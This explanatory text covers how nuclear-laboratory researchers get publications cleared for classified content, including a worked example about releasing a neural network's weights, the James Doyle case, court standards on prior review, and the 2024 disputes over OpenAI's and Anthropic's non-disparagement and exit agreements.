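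Authors submit manuscripts by email. Anyone who suspects that a manuscript contains classified information should first phone the review team and ask how to send it securely, because emailing it over an ordinary system could be a security violation.

### A worked example: a machine-learning model

Suppose Pruitt trains a neural network to predict how a plutonium alloy responds to pressure. A full simulation takes six hours on a classified computer, while the network gives an approximate answer in under a second. She trains it on 10,000 simulations, 400 of which cover the alloy at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The other 9,600 cover conditions that occur only inside a nuclear explosion.

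She wants to publish the method and some benchmark plots, and to release the training data and the network's weights (the numbers it learned during training). The decisions below apply the general rules. A real classifier would work from the classification guides, and any guide topic written for machine-learning models would take priority over the reasoning here.

#### The method

Mathematics, like basic science, is presumed to be unclassified, so the network's design and training method should be the easiest parts of the paper to clear. They still need a review because the paper is in a classified subject area.

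A reviewer would examine the details specific to the alloy most closely. A table of the network's inputs might reveal which quantities weapon designers track, and the range of each input might reveal how extreme the conditions become. Pruitt could remove the table and demonstrate the method on a common metal, using data the government has already released.

#### The training data

The 9,600 high-pressure simulations should stay classified for the same reason as the high-pressure half of Pruitt's first paper. She could argue that the data is not mainly useful for weapons because astronomers or geologists need it too. But if the data is already classified under the guides, she would have to persuade headquarters rather than her classifier.

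The opposite presumption applies to the other 400 results, as it does to the room-temperature half of that paper. But they came from a classified computer, so someone must review them before she can treat them as unclassified. The reviewer would also consider whether the 400 results together amount to a classified compilation.

If a program always produces the same kind of output, Order 475.2B lets a classification officer approve that output once, and the approval holds until someone adds or changes a field. This would not help with Pruitt's simulations as they stand, because their classification depends on the pressure she enters. It might help if she had a version of the program that could run only at ordinary pressure.

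#### The weights

The hardest decision is whether to release the weights. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals" classified information. No one could read a material property directly from a file of several million numbers, but anyone who loads the weights into the right program can get a good estimate of the plutonium alloy's density at a weapon pressure.

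Under the general rules, the weights should be treated as Restricted Data unless headquarters decides otherwise. Pruitt might object that the network only approximates the simulations and may not reproduce any of them exactly. That would matter if its errors were large enough to make its answers useless, but the main claim of her paper is that the network is accurate.

Deleting the training data from the release would not solve the problem, because the network would still output the answers. Releasing half the weights in one place and half in another would not solve it either, because of the Keystone Principle.

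Once a reviewer has cleared the 400 ordinary-pressure simulations, she could train a second network on them and ask to release it. In a separate review of that network, the reviewer should test its predictions at high pressure, in case its design includes enough weapons physics to make them accurate outside its training range. The program that runs the network would also need a software release and an export check.

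#### The benchmark plots

A plot of predicted against simulated density would publish the classified data in graphical form, so it should stay out of the paper. Removing the units from the axes might not be enough. Suppose one plot shows the alloy changing suddenly at 0.4 on a pressure scale from 0 to 1, and Pruitt has already said in a public talk that the scale ended at 200 units. A reader can multiply the two numbers and place the change at 80 units. A reader couldn't work this out from either number alone, so this is a possible case of classification by association.

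A single average error for the whole test set reveals much less, because it does not show the error at any particular pressure. A graph of error against pressure is riskier, since networks often do worst where a material's behaviour changes abruptly, and a peak in the error could reveal the pressure at which that change occurs. The safest benchmark is a full set of plots for the common metal.

| Part of the release | Likely decision under the general rules | What Pruitt could publish |
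|---|---|---|
| Method | Unclassified, after removing weapon-specific details | Network design and training procedure |
| Training data | High-pressure results classified; ordinary-pressure results probably not | The 400 ordinary-pressure results, after review |
| Weights | Restricted Data, or protected as at least Secret until headquarters decides | Weights of a second network trained on cleared data, after review |
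| Benchmark plots | Classified if they reveal the alloy's behaviour at weapon pressures | Plots for the common metal, and perhaps one average error for the alloy |

Pruitt should send the weights separately from the main submission, so that reviewing them doesn't delay sending the method and the common-metal plots to the journal. If no guide covers the weights and headquarters receives them on 1 March, the director has until 31 March to decide whether existing guidance already classifies them, and until 30 May to make a new determination.

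## Contesting a classification decision about a publication

A laboratory can approve a paper and decide after publication that it contains classified information. In 2013, Los Alamos did this to James Doyle, a political scientist who had worked there on nuclear security since 1997. Doyle tried several of the remedies within the Department of Energy (DOE), and his first complaint failed at every stage.

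### The James Doyle case

Doyle's article, "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", appeared on the website of the London journal *Survival* on 1 February 2013. He argued that nuclear deterrence was a myth, that luck had saved the world from several nuclear catastrophes during the Cold War, and that the United States would be safer if nobody had nuclear weapons. He wrote the article in his own time and included a note that the views were his own. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2014), a non-profit investigative newsroom, laboratory rules did not require him to submit private writing for review. He submitted it anyway, and Diana Hollis, an analyst in the classification office, cleared it for unlimited public release on 29 January.

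On 6 February his supervisor told him that senior managers wanted copies of everything he had published. Later that day, two members of a security team told him that the *Survival* article contained classified information. A scientist in the weapons directorate and a House Armed Services Committee staff member had each raised the concern.

The laboratory's chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, held a meeting the next day. Four derivative classifiers, including Doyle, thought the article was unclassified. Gerth overruled them, and DOE's Office of Classification and the State Department later agreed with him.

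Neither the laboratory nor Doyle would identify the secret. Outside specialists guessed that it was a reference to Israel having nuclear weapons, which the US government does not officially confirm. The State Department's involvement fits that guess, because that department has no jurisdiction over atomic energy secrets and would have had little reason to review a passage on weapon design. If the guess is right, Doyle told readers nothing new, but the Energy Department's "no comment" policy bars cleared employees from confirming a classified fact even after newspapers have printed it.

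Doyle argued that, under that policy, officials should have said nothing about his article instead of classifying it under a different bulletin. He added in a letter to the Energy Secretary (Doyle, 2015, *Doyle Whistleblower Case*) that the officer who classified his article had cleared an official laboratory publication containing the same information two months later.

The laboratory suspended his clearance for a month, withdrew his access to sensitive compartmented information, cancelled his work travel and made him bring in his home computer so that security staff could delete drafts. Nobody asked *Survival* to take the article down, according to its editor.

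David Clark, who examined the dispute for the laboratory's research integrity office, reported in September 2013 that Doyle and the officials had all acted in good faith. He found no violation of intellectual freedom, but he called the classification guidance "vague and confusing" and asked how many classifiers an employee had to consult before believing the answer. He recommended that staff submit all private writing related to their laboratory work. This would not have helped Doyle, who had submitted his article and received an answer that was later reversed.

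#### The complaint and the dismissal

In November 2013 Doyle filed a retaliation complaint under the department's contractor employee protection programme. The NNSA dismissed it without a hearing, and the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals upheld the dismissal on 24 June 2014 (*In the matter of James E. Doyle*).

The office rejected the NNSA's argument that Doyle fell under the programme's exclusion for people who improperly reveal classified information while making a protected disclosure. He had published a journal article, not reported wrongdoing to an official. But the office accepted the NNSA's other ground, that his complaint had no merit on its face. Doyle needed to have disclosed a substantial violation of law to be protected, and the office held that "a debatable assertion that an official misapplied classification guidance" was not enough. It also found no abuse of authority, because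 making classification decisions was part of Gerth's job.

Los Alamos laid Doyle off two weeks later, on 8 July. It cited "the lack of available or anticipated funding in his area of expertise" and said the decision was unrelated to his publications. He was the only person laid off in his group of about 50, and the Center for Public Integrity had asked the NNSA about his case the day before. But his retired supervisor, who respected his work, recalled that money for it had been hard to find. Doyle's lawyers put the chance that he would be the one chosen at 2 percent, but that figure unrealistically assumes the laboratory picked a name at random.

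In August, Doyle's lawyers (Mark S. Zaid, P.C., 2014) appealed to the Secretary of Energy. They argued that the classification might itself have been retaliation, and that the department should have let Doyle gather evidence before ruling on whether it was. Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman rejected the appeal, according to Birch's *Senior DOE Official Wants Probe Into Firing of Los Alamos Dissident* (2014).

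Their procedural complaint is persuasive. Doyle never got a hearing on why officials had classified the article, though he might well have lost after one. Clark had considered the officials' motives, but he worked for the laboratory, and according to the Center for Public Integrity, his report did not explain in detail how he reached his conclusion.

#### The department's promises

In September 2014, the head of the NNSA, Frank Klotz, asked the inspector general to find out whether the article had caused the layoff, and agreed to review the department's classification standards for clarity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity* (2014) quotes the letter in which its president had requested that review, arguing that two reviewers should never be able to reach opposite conclusions about a manuscript. In November, Senator Markey (2014)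 told the Energy Secretary that the procedures were, at best, "too vague to be uniformly applied".

The Federation asked for too much, because reviewers have to judge what a reader could infer, and they will sometimes disagree. A laboratory can still make sure that any disagreement comes up before publication, for example by sending every paper on a disputed subject to the classification officer first.

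In November 2014 the NNSA accepted Doyle's second complaint, which concerned his layoff, and he and the laboratory began mediation the following January, according to Jacobson's *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst* (2015). In August 2015 the contractor asked the department to dismiss that complaint too. The inspector general had still not carried out the promised inquiry into the layoff, according to a statement by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015). Public reporting on the case largely ends at that point.

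### What the inspector general found at Los Alamos

The inspector general did investigate the laboratory's classification office after a separate complaint about the classification officer. An apparent draft of the findings appeared on a blog in January 2015. Jacobson's *Draft DOE IG Report Raises Problems With LANL Classification Officer* (2015) describes the draft, which listed six documents that the laboratory had misclassified and accused managers of ignoring complaints.

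The final version, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015), is dated 11 February and confirms both points. Four of the six errors followed from a single classification bulletin. The officer had not made sure that derivative classifiers received it, or explained how to apply it. As a result:

- Two analysts in turn judged an employee's article to be unclassified, one before publication and one after, and the officer then classified it.
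- A manager who had never received the bulletin approved a presentation, and an employee unknowingly revealed classified information at a large public event.

The officer told investigators that he had put the bulletin on a shared drive and asked an analyst to distribute it. The analysts denied this, and he could not produce the written delegation that the department's order required. His guidance on applying the bulletin came almost two years late, and he did not distribute it properly.

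He made the other two errors himself. He wrote a paper on a classified subject on an unclassified system and sent it to a colleague at Sandia. He also approved a research proposal that another agency later found to be classified, and a copy marked unclassified stayed in the laboratory's library for six months. He reported neither incident to the security team, although he was required to report both. Managers said they had total confidence in him and the complaints came from disgruntled employees.

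The report names nobody, but the article in the first example closely matches Doyle's. Gerth, who had retired in 2014, told the Center for Public Integrity (2015) that the report was "technically inaccurate". Doyle was disappointed too, because he believed his article should never have been classified. A spokeswoman for the inspector general replied that investigators had looked only at how managers ran the office, not at whether it classified too much.

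The findings make it hard to blame Doyle for relying on the clearance, since the office had not given its own analysts the guidance they needed. But they also hurt him, because the inspector general treated the clearance as the mistake and the later classification as the correction.

#### An unauthorised reviewer

In June 2021 the DOE Office of Inspector General received an anonymous complaint that a Triad employee had been impersonating a derivative classifier for more than a year. Its report, *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022), confirmed that the employee had reviewed and marked five documents without authority. Authorised reviewers later found that all five were marked correctly.

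The word "impersonating" was probably unfair, because a manager had shown the employee an unofficial list of classifiers with the employee's name on it, and the employee had taken a course that qualified people to classify only emails. Several divisions kept their own lists because they thought they could maintain them better than the Classification Office. The official website was unreliable too. Laboratory procedures still linked to an old version, which in October 2020 had not been updated for nine months. Staff could also skip the annual security training and go straight to the test, which had no question on how to find a classifier.

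The risk was mainly to internal documents, which staff could have reviewed outside RASSTI, the online system for papers intended for release. RASSTI lets authors choose only from authorised reviewers. The laboratory agreed to all four recommendations, including periodic checks of internal documents, and promised to finish by September 2022. Federal evaluators had found the Classification Office short of staff in 2017 and 2019, but by August 2021 they considered its staffing sufficient.

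Joan Pruitt can protect herself against both kinds of failure by using the official system, keeping the written approval with the exact version it covers, and asking whether the reviewer has the latest bulletins on her subject. If someone later classifies her paper, those records are her best evidence that she had no reason to think it was classified, which is ISOO's test for liability under SF 312. She could still lose her clearance or her job. The department's order protects classification officials from penalties for reasonable mistakes, but it does not extend that protection to authors who rely on those officials.

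### Challenging the decision inside the department

Pruitt should start by asking the reviewer which passage is the problem and whether different wording would fix it. If she still thinks the decision is wrong, she can challenge it formally, through a procedure that depends on the kind of information.

| | Restricted Data | National Security Information |
|---|---|---|
| First decision on the challenge | Director of the Office of Classification | Director of the Office of Classification |
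| Appeal within the department | Head of environment, health, safety and security | Head of environment, health, safety and security |
| Appeal outside the department | None | Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel |

Anyone with access to Restricted Data (RD) who believes information is improperly classified is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it (Code of Federal Regulations, *How are challenges to the classification and declassification of RD*). Pruitt can write to the director at any time without going through Triad. Agencies must ensure that nobody faces retribution for a challenge and must give an initial response within 60 days.

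A challenger can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification if an agency has not answered within 180 days. This helps Pruitt less than it helps people at other agencies, because at the Department of Energy the director is the official whose answer she would already be waiting for.

She has a similar problem if headquarters made the original decision. In the earlier example of her neural network, the director had until 30 May to decide whether the weights were Restricted Data. If the director decides on that day that they are, and she challenges the decision on 1 June, the same director should respond by 31 July. Only the head of environment, health, safety and security can look at the question afresh. She must protect the weights as classified while the challenge is pending, so a challenge is of little use to anyone with a conference deadline.

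A challenge about National Security Information can go beyond the Department of Energy to the appeals panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies that can overrule the department. Under ISOO's rules, a challenger can appeal to the panel after 120 days without an answer. The information at issue in Doyle's case was apparently National Security Information, and in September 2014 his lawyer planned to take the classification decision to ISOO, whose director serves as the panel's executive secretary.

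Not every author can use these routes. Section 1.8 of Executive Order 13526 excludes documents that must be submitted for review under an approved nondisclosure agreement. This exclusion would apply to a novel submitted under Form 4414, but probably not to a paper that Pruitt submits under the department's own rules. Retired scientists no longer have access to Restricted Data, so they cannot formally challenge its classification. They can instead request a declassification review, like any member of the public.

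### The ban on classifying to hide wrongdoing

Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. The nuclear regulations contain a similar ban for Restricted Data.

The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment has no procedure of its own. An author can raise it in a challenge to the classification, in a complaint to the inspector general or in court. In Doyle's retaliation case, his lawyers argued that if officials had classified his article because it embarrassed the laboratory, they had broken a binding rule, and he had therefore disclosed a substantial violation of law.

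The order prohibits classification only when it is done "in order to" conceal, and that purpose is hard to prove because a fact can be both embarrassing and properly classified. Doyle's best evidence was that the same officer had cleared the same information in another publication. That would prove inconsistency, and perhaps favouritism, but the State Department, which had no obvious motive to protect Los Alamos from embarrassment, had also agreed that the information was classified.

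His lawyers also cited the order's limits on reclassifying information after the government has declassified and released it. These limits probably did not apply, because Hollis had decided that the article contained nothing classified, and such a decision does not declassify anything. Where the limits do apply, the head of the agency must personally approve the reclassification in writing, and it must be possible to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Los Alamos could hardly have met the second condition, since the article was already on the internet. An author who quotes a formally declassified document is therefore safer than one who relies on a reviewer's approval.

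### What the government has to show in court

Courts have developed their standards mostly in cases about the CIA, whose officers promise to submit their writing for review. Three of the decisions come from two federal appeals courts, neither of which covers New Mexico. Pruitt could sue the Department of Energy in Washington, D.C., where *McGehee v. Casey* is binding.

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit enforced former CIA officer Victor Marchetti's secrecy agreement. The government had to show that the information was classified, that Marchetti had learned it through his work and that the government had not officially disclosed it. The court would not examine whether officials had classified it correctly. It also held that rumour and speculation do not count as disclosure, because an insider's confirmation would make them more credible. The CIA had to respond to a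 submission within 30 days, and Marchetti could ask a judge to review a refusal.

This standard left authors almost no grounds for contesting a classification decision. In 1975, later in the dispute, the same court let judges ask whether officials could properly classify that kind of information, but told them to presume that the officials had done their job correctly.

***McGehee v. Casey* (1983).** Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, wrote an article accusing the agency of spreading false information about the war in El Salvador. The CIA deleted passages that it had classified as Secret, and he sued. The D.C. Circuit upheld the deletions, but it required more from the government than *Marchetti* had. The agency must give reasonably specific reasons and show a logical connection between the deleted text and the harm it predicts. Judges review the classification decision themselves,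 in private if necessary. They defer to the agency's expertise about the harm, but they may not presume that it acted properly if it gives no rational explanation.

In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials and service members asked the Fourth Circuit to strike down the entire review systems of four agencies. They complained of vague submission rules, long delays and reviewers with too much discretion. The court applied *Snepp* and asked only whether the systems were a reasonable way to protect a substantial government interest. It decided that they were, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The government did not have to defend any particular deletion, so the decision doesn't stop an author from suing over one.

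### Testing the standards on three passages

Suppose a former intelligence analyst who has promised to submit her writing for review wants to publish three passages. The first mentions that a US ally has nuclear weapons, which newspapers widely report but the government has never confirmed. The second describes a secret programme's cost overrun, which an official has classified without giving a specific reason. The third gives the date of a weapon test from a report the government has officially released.

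| Passage | *Marchetti*, as first decided | *McGehee* |
|---|---|---|
| The ally's weapons | Government wins, because press reports are not official disclosure | Government probably wins, if it explains how confirmation would harm relations with the ally |
| The cost overrun | Government wins by showing that the passage is classified | Author wins, unless the government explains what an adversary could learn from the figure |
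| The test date | Author wins | Author wins |

The two standards differ only on the cost overrun, which is also the passage an agency would be most tempted to hide for bad reasons. *McGehee* is therefore much the better rule for a whistleblower, even though McGehee himself lost. *Edgar* would not help her with any of the passages, because the court in that case never looked at individual text.

Doyle's article would probably have failed under either standard if outsiders are right about what the secret was. His stronger argument would have been that the laboratory had no right to punish him for a clearance error, but none of these cases deals with that.

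### The Progressive and people who signed nothing

The CIA cases depend on a promise. The Atomic Energy Act applies to everyone, and in 1979 the government used it against a magazine.

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his account. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data and asked for an injunction under the Act, which lets courts block violations before they happen.

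In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979 that barred the magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He held that publishing Restricted Data counted as "communicating" it under the Atomic Energy Act, and that the government had shown a danger of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren feared that the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, although he accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. He also thought that wrongly allowing publication could be far more disastrous than wrongly preventing it.

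Eight years earlier, the government had failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because no statute had authorised an injunction and the papers were historical.

The injunction did not last. A researcher found a mistakenly declassified weapons report on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

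No appeals court ever decided whether Warren was right, so other judges need not follow him, but the statute is still in force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Energy cannot delegate their power to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. This helps guard against overcautious officials, but it does not give a private author a hearing.

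The case matters to Pruitt because the government could ask for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, as it did against Morland's publisher, if she tried to publish her high-pressure results without approval. It would not have to rely on a contract, so it could do this even though her 2013 version of SF 312 contains no promise to submit her work. It would also have stronger evidence than it had against Morland's publisher because she has worked on actual weapons.

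### Whether prior review is constitutional

Critics argue that publication review is a prior restraint. An author must get permission from an official whom the work may criticize, and has to wait while other people debate the same question freely. Vague rules also lead people to submit more than necessary or write nothing. The plaintiffs in *Edgar* made this argument about whole review systems because suing over one deletion takes years and leaves the rules unchanged.

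The government answers that employees accept review in exchange for access to secrets, and that punishment after publication cannot make a fact secret again. It also argues that delay is the only harm to the author, since unclassified text is eventually released. The Supreme Court largely accepted this reasoning in *Snepp*, at least for the CIA.

The argument from consent is weaker at a national laboratory, because a plutonium physicist has few other employers to choose from and must submit nuclear information whether or not she has agreed to. The argument from irreversible harm is much stronger there. It justifies reviewing a paper on weapon physics before anyone outside can read it, but it doesn't justify delaying an article on deterrence policy for long, since a reviewer is unlikely to find anything in it that isn't already widely known.

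No ruling in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed these standards. The pending proposal to end the nuclear classification regulations in 2031 matters more for laboratory authors, because those regulations let them take a challenge straight to headquarters and ban retribution. If the regulations lapsed, Pruitt would have to rely on whatever classification order is in Triad's contract, and the department can rewrite its orders without seeking public comment.

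## Reading the employment and exit agreements of AI companies

If Joan Pruitt left Los Alamos for an AI company, her new confidentiality agreement would be a private contract and would not have to include the required statement. Several other laws would limit what it could prohibit, but each protects only certain people when they disclose certain subjects to certain recipients. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements showed how much a company could still prohibit under those laws.

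### What departing OpenAI staff had to sign

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described a secret OpenAI exit agreement. Willison (2024) reposted the main passage the same day. The agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned by working there.

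OpenAI's non-disparagement clause covered even opinions based entirely on public information. Piper gave the example of a former employee telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper is poor.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, reprinted the clause that gave the company its leverage, along with Piper's explanation of how it worked:

1. New employees received much of their pay as "profit participation units", which for many were worth more than their salary. The joining papers required anyone who left to sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days, or their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero".
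2. When someone left, OpenAI sent them a long contract under the name of a general release. It contained the non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality clause covering the contract itself, and terms on arbitration, recruiting former colleagues and "noninterference".
3. Former employees could sell their units only at sales that the company organised, called tender offers, and the company could decide who took part.

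A release of claims ordinarily means giving up the right to sue over past events, so even a careful reader of the joining papers would not have expected a lifetime ban on criticism. The papers required a release of claims about matters "up to and including the time of" departure, and a promise not to criticise the company in the future does not release any claim. A departing employee could have argued that a one-page waiver met the condition, but they would have had to win that argument while the company could cancel their units.

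They also had little time to find a lawyer. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for an extension. When one employee got legal advice and declined to sign, OpenAI made a different threat. Unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, which would have left him with units he had no way to sell. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

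Some people who commented at the time thought the terms were normal. One, quoted by thezvi, said every offer letter he had signed included a non-disparagement clause. Employers also commonly offer severance pay in exchange for such a promise. In both cases the employee can decide whether the promise is worth making for money they don't yet have. OpenAI, however, asked for the promise in return for pay its staff had already earned, and Piper found only one other major company, TikTok, that did something similar.

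Secrecy about how a powerful AI system works is much easier to defend than a ban on criticising the company. Rob Bensinger, another commentator quoted by thezvi, wanted AI companies to guard their technical secrets more closely. He objected, however, to a rule that let former staff praise the company but not criticise it. Outsiders who heard only the praise would be misled.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

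Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

Reports differ on how much that put at risk. A New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald gives Kokotajlo's own figure of roughly $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts it at about $2 million. The units had no public market price, and Kokotajlo wrote in a discussion thread started by simeon c that he was unsure how to value them, but he estimated that they made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If $1.7 million was 85 percent, the family had about $2 million and would have had about $300,000 without the units.

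| | If he signed | If he refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | Kept, unless he later broke the agreement | Cancelled, on the wording of the joining papers |
| Selling the equity | Only at tender offers, if OpenAI let him take part | Nothing to sell |
| Criticising OpenAI from public information | Prohibited for life | Allowed |
| Revealing OpenAI's confidential information | Prohibited | Still prohibited, under the terms he signed on joining |

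Refusing therefore left him free to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets. Even if he had signed, he would have had to be careful what he said for as long as he held the units, or risk losing the money.

The expected cost to Kokotajlo of refusing depended on how likely OpenAI was to carry out its threat. If he put the chance at one in two, the expected cost was $850,000, and at one in ten it was $170,000. He had no past cases to judge by. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused before him. He kept his equity, as he confirmed in May 2024, but only because OpenAI backed down after the press reports.

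### OpenAI's response

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that staff had already been rewriting the exit papers for about a month. He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

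OpenAI said it had never taken back equity. If everyone had signed, the company would have had no occasion to carry out its threat to do so, and an outsider can learn very little from the statement.

On 22 May Vox published company documents that cast doubt on Altman's account of what he knew. They included incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed documents containing the threat. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but it weakens the argument that junior staff added the provision without approval. The dispute continued into 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. A former employee's declaration in the case disputed Altman's version of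 events.

OpenAI went further after the documents came out, removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, promising not to cancel vested equity, and releasing former employees from the old clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee, so both sides may want to keep it. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had also changed its share sale policy to treat current and former staff alike, which dealt with the threat about tender offers.

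Outsiders could not easily check who had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release, and that anyone still bound by the agreement could not admit it. It invited former staff to post a notice if they were free to speak, so that readers could draw conclusions from the missing names. Piper thought this was too pessimistic. She was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone, and apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and not received the email. Later events support her view, since twelve former employees accused OpenAI of betraying its mission in a public court filing, which would have been a large risk if they were still bound.

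Altman's defence also raised a legal problem for the old agreements. A contract normally needs "consideration", something each side gives in return for the other's promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, asked what former employees had received for their silence if their equity had been safe all along. His argument is good because the exit agreement named the equity as the consideration. But few people would have wanted to be the first to test it in court with most of their savings at stake.

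Even without any clause about speech, holding equity that is hard to sell can make a former employee cautious about speaking. Fortune (July 2026) quoted a former OpenAI researcher, Ho, who worried about what would happen to vested equity that made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Someone in that position has a financial reason not to damage the company's reputation, which no law on agreements can remove.

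### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Whistleblower Network News, eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The NZ Herald reported that several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation.

The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

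- Companies would not make or enforce agreements against criticism about risk, or punish that criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
- Staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

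The first principle covered both of OpenAI's threats, because "hindering" includes exclusion from a tender offer as well as cancellation. The fourth would have let staff take confidential information to the public, which is much more than whistleblower law usually allows. TechRepublic summarised it more narrowly, as an end to retaliation against whistleblowers.

William Saunders, a signatory who had worked on OpenAI's safety research, explained how he thought the principles should work in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separated trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or safety measures that give the company no commercial advantage. Under that distinction, an employee could reveal that managers had skipped a safety test without revealing how the model works.

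The distinction is useful but would not always be easy to apply. A description of a weakness in a model's safeguards might have no value to a competitor and still help someone misuse the model. The fourth principle also left open who decides that the other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use a proper anonymous process once one existed, but a company and a frustrated employee are likely to disagree about whether it has worked.

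Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who advised the group without charge, argued that ordinary whistleblower law was a poor fit because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. In 2024 an employee who thought a planned model was dangerous might have had no illegal conduct to report. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline, but it did not adopt the four principles.

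### The complaint to the SEC and Senator Grassley's letter

In the same period, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC, the securities regulator. They followed it with a letter to the agency's chair on 1 July 2024, which Senator Charles Grassley's office gave to the Associated Press. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* carried the agency's report. The letter accused OpenAI of using agreements that:

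- banned disparagement with no exception for reports to the SEC
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities
- made staff keep the agreements themselves confidential
- made staff give up the rewards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce all its agreements, tell everyone who had signed one that they could report to the agency, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. OpenAI told the press that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make lawful disclosures and it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

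On 1 August, after two calls between their staff in July, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and asked for copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. His third question was about SEC investigations, and he set a deadline of 15 August.

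The question about permission mattered most, because asking for permission would have identified the employee to the company. Altman wrote publicly at about that time that in May OpenAI had cancelled its non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, which partly answers the first question. A full reply to all three questions does not appear to be public.

There is no public record of SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint, decided not to act because OpenAI had changed its terms, or is still considering it. Fixing an agreement does not prevent a penalty, since the SEC fined KBR over wording the company had already corrected.

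### Anthropic and other companies

When Piper broke the OpenAI story, she wrote that the other leading AI companies did not have similar policies. She was right about vested equity, but less clearly right about non-disparagement. In mid-2024 Habryka wrote that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise.

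Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had decided these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

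McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, replied that his was clear and explicitly barred him from discussing its existence. Anthropic had since released him from it. His reply suggests that Habryka was right about the secrecy, though the money at stake was an extra payment, not equity that people already owned.

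The July statement was also narrower than a full release, because someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's management for reasons unrelated to safety would still have been bound by their promise. In October 2024 the company added a version of the commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Under that version, Anthropic would not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and no such clause would stop people from disclosing that the clause existed. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in the same month. A company can revise such policies without its employees' consent, so a new employee should ask for the same promise in their contract.

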